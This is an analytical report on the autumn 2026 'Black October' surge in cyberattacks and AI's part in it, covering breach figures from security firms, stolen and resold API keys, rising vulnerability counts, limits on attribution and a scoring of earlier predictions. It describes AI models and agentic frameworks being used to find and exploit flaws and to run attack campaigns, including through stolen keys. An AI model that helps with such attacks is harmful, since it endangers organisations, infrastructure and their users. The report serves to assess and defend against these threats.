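Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily average rose from fewer than seven to about 52. The PHP flaws became public after this period, so they cannot explain the rise. Many of the breaches may have involved AI. Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that on 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled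 campaigns that had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

*Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Claims Journal, 2026) gives the most detailed figures, from a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms. Most of the firms reported large increases in breaches in October, but their figures varied widely.

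| Firm | Change in October 2026 | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sygnia | Attacks tripled | October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents more than doubled | Average for 2026 |
| Kroll | Incidents up 72% | October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | Incidents up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents up 41%, severe incidents level | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos | Incidents flat, billable hours up 23% | October 2025 |
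| Huntress | Incidents flat | October 2025 |

Other firms counted requests for help, which can rise much faster than breaches. GuidePoint Security had five times as many calls from regular customers for its response teams, and Wiz had three times as many requests to investigate suspected breaches. Worried customers may call without having been attacked, and victims may have to call several firms. Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October alone as in the first half of the year. If every victim has to call three firms to find one with room, the industry records three requests for each breach.

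A GuidePoint analyst told Sabin that ransomware gangs had already returned from a summer lull before Black October, so Cisco's comparison with the average for the year may include a seasonal effect. Comparing October with the previous October avoids that problem but does not show when the increase began. A firm whose caseload grew by 3 per cent every month would report a 43 per cent rise over the year (1.03¹² ≈ 1.43) even if nothing unusual happened in the autumn. Rapid7's rise was 41 per cent, and one of its vice presidents described it as a year-long climb.

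The rise in attacks was probably real, though these figures don't show how large it was across the economy. Firms that sell incident response benefit from alarm about attacks, but Reuters found flat figures as well as large increases, and government reports from Britain and Japan also indicate an increase.

### Stolen and resold access

The resellers mentioned by the British agency are important because they let attackers use hosted models without an account of their own. Programs send requests to a hosted model through an interface called an API, and the developer uses each customer's secret key to identify whom to bill. Someone who steals a key can use the model at the owner's expense or sell access to others. *AI-powered cyberattacks fuel 'Black October' fears* (Knutsson, 2026) describes a start-up founder who woke up to $449 in unexpected charges from OpenAI and Anthropic after someone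 misused his company's stolen keys.

These requests appear to the developer to come from a legitimate customer. The same was true of the stolen Claude installations in the OALABS attacker's files. OpenAI requires individual members to use a physical security key at login, but this may not help here, because a program that uses an API key does not log in the way a person does.

Still, the developer can cancel a stolen key when it notices the abuse, which nobody can do to a private copy of an open model. The agency does not say how many attacks used each route, so the rise can't be attributed to open weights alone, and the developers of hosted models could have stopped some of it.

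### A steady share of a larger total

By mid-November, people had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic, a French technology site, reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

The steady percentage sounds reassuring, but the number of exploited flaws depends on the total as well. If N is the number of recorded flaws and s is the share that attackers exploit, the number exploited is

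E = s × N.

At a share of 1.4 per cent, 700 of every 50,000 recorded flaws are exploited, and 1,400 of every 100,000. Fewer than 50,000 flaws were recorded in 2025, so the number exploited has at least doubled if the share is the same. It could have stayed at 700 only if the share had fallen to 0.7 per cent. Six weeks of 2026 remained, and at the same pace the year would end with about 114,000 recorded flaws, 1,600 of them exploited.

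The steady share means that the average risk from any one flaw is unchanged, but a company now has twice as many flaws to check.

The share of flaws that attackers exploited did not fall, even though defenders with AI tools find many obscure flaws that attackers would never bother with. VulnCheck's figures suggest that attackers do exploit such flaws less often. They had exploited two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, or about 0.5 per cent, whereas one would expect six at the general rate of 1.4 per cent. If half of all the flaws recorded in 2026 were like those, attackers would have to exploit about 2.3 per cent of the other half to keep the average at 1.4 per cent. But the sample is small, and the difference could be due to chance.

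Officials gave a more cautious account of exploitation. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that by 3 November experts had not observed a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discoveries. This seems to conflict with the calculation, but the experts may have been looking at something different. VulnCheck's share is based on how many flaws attackers use, not how many organisations they attack with each one. Attackers may use one flaw against a single company, while a flaw in PHP can affect millions of websites.

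The share will also change as attackers have more time to exploit the newest flaws. It excludes attacks that need no software flaw, such as those that use a stolen password or a forgotten access key.

The number of fixes also rose. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in the same month. Defenders who install updates quickly benefit greatly, but each published fix also gives attackers a clue to the flaw, as the Firefox experiment showed, which puts those who update slowly at risk.

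### What the figures leave open

Victims usually cannot tell which model an attacker used. They can find the commands an intruder ran and the files left behind, but commands don't necessarily identify the model that wrote them, and the same framework can often run on different models. Investigators learn more when an attacker leaves AI logs on an unprotected server. The attackers whose logs Cisco Talos examined in August mostly used hosted models. Nobody has published a comparable sample from October.

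It is also unclear what would have happened if Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3's weights private. Attackers would still have had older open models, stolen keys and the agentic frameworks. The weaknesses that the British agency saw under attack were already known, and GLM-5.3's ability to build new exploits matters least for those. The model may have helped attackers in other ways, such as by making long attacks cheaper or more reliable, but a better framework could have done the same at about the same time. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know which attackers switched models, when, and how their success changed.

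Part of the increase could come from better detection. The British agency says the frameworks are noisy, which makes them easy to spot. Suppose investigators notice 30 per cent of quiet attacks by people and 60 per cent of noisy automated ones. If attackers switched entirely from the quiet attacks to the automated ones, recorded attacks would double even if the total number of attacks stayed the same. Publicity can have a similar effect, because people who read about Black October look harder for signs of a break-in and report more of what they find.

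Joshua Saxe, who argued that GLM-5.2 was a greater danger than Mythos, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that no part of the US government tracks how attackers use AI and works out what should be done about it. He wants an independent observatory to estimate how ransomware gangs use AI from indirect evidence, since nobody can observe it directly. Without one, governments will have to decide on restrictions using figures like October's.

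### Whether AI has favoured defenders

In the same interview, given before Black October, Saxe said AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers. Defenders had used it to fix tens of thousands of flaws, while attackers still relied mostly on known flaws and on tricking people into giving them access. He concluded that the US government should have allowed Mythos and GPT-5.6 to be released sooner. He also expects AI to help defenders monitor their networks, a job that has always needed more people than they could hire.

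Saxe's argument is strongest for companies that write software, since they can check their code before selling it. It is much weaker for a regional hospital group, which may have one or two people looking after its computers. Saxe acknowledges this and says such organisations are often the victims. He also says that criminal groups, like other businesses, take time to adopt new tools, so the lack of major damage by the summer did not mean there would be none later.

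Experts quoted on 17 September in CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) also thought that established security measures could largely control the risk. By the end of October, Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, was describing the month's incidents as a sign that AI had given attackers an edge.

The British agency takes a position between the two. According to Martin, its annual review says that defenders will keep the structural advantage because they own the systems, can monitor and change them, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. But the agency warns that defenders will have to invest to use this advantage. David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. Chismon's view fits the events of October better.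 Microsoft could fix 1,400 flaws in a month, but its customers still had to install the fixes, and the firms that investigate break-ins could not find enough staff. At Palo Alto Networks, investigations that one consultant used to handle now needed five to 20 people, according to Sabin.

### Scoring the predictions

| Prediction | What supports it | What counts against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 7 April: the fallout could be severe | Reported attacks rose in several countries | Little could, because it gives no size or date |
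| Mowshowitz, 9 April: zero-day exploits for nearly all software, and chaos | AI turned up critical flaws in widely used software | The NCSC saw attackers using known weaknesses |
| Wiblin, 10 April: a disaster if criminals or hostile states got the model | The FBI reported AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure | By 30 October, the trouble had mostly affected large digital services |
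| Lambert, about the beginning of October: an open Mythos in April would have been more or less fine | There had been no general breakdown by 30 October | Responders had to turn victims away, even after months of repairs |

On 30 October, Lambert largely stood by his claim but was nervous. He was no longer sure that "fine" described what he now called a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software. He gave more credit to people in AI safety who had warned of an unstable period without predicting a catastrophe.

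Lambert's description of an acceleration fits the autumn attacks better than any other prediction does. But his evidence that little had changed was out of date within weeks, and the attacks could not show whether his claim about April was true.

On 29 October hackers stole $6 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in the largest single loss of the autumn. This theft does not settle the matter either, because Reuters mentions it in its account of Black October without explaining what part AI played, and Lambert notes that cryptocurrency companies have a long history of large thefts.

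The predictions of disaster could still come true. In November the head of the British agency warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents over the coming months. By early December, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was stronger than GLM-5.3 on some tests, had been public for only a few weeks.
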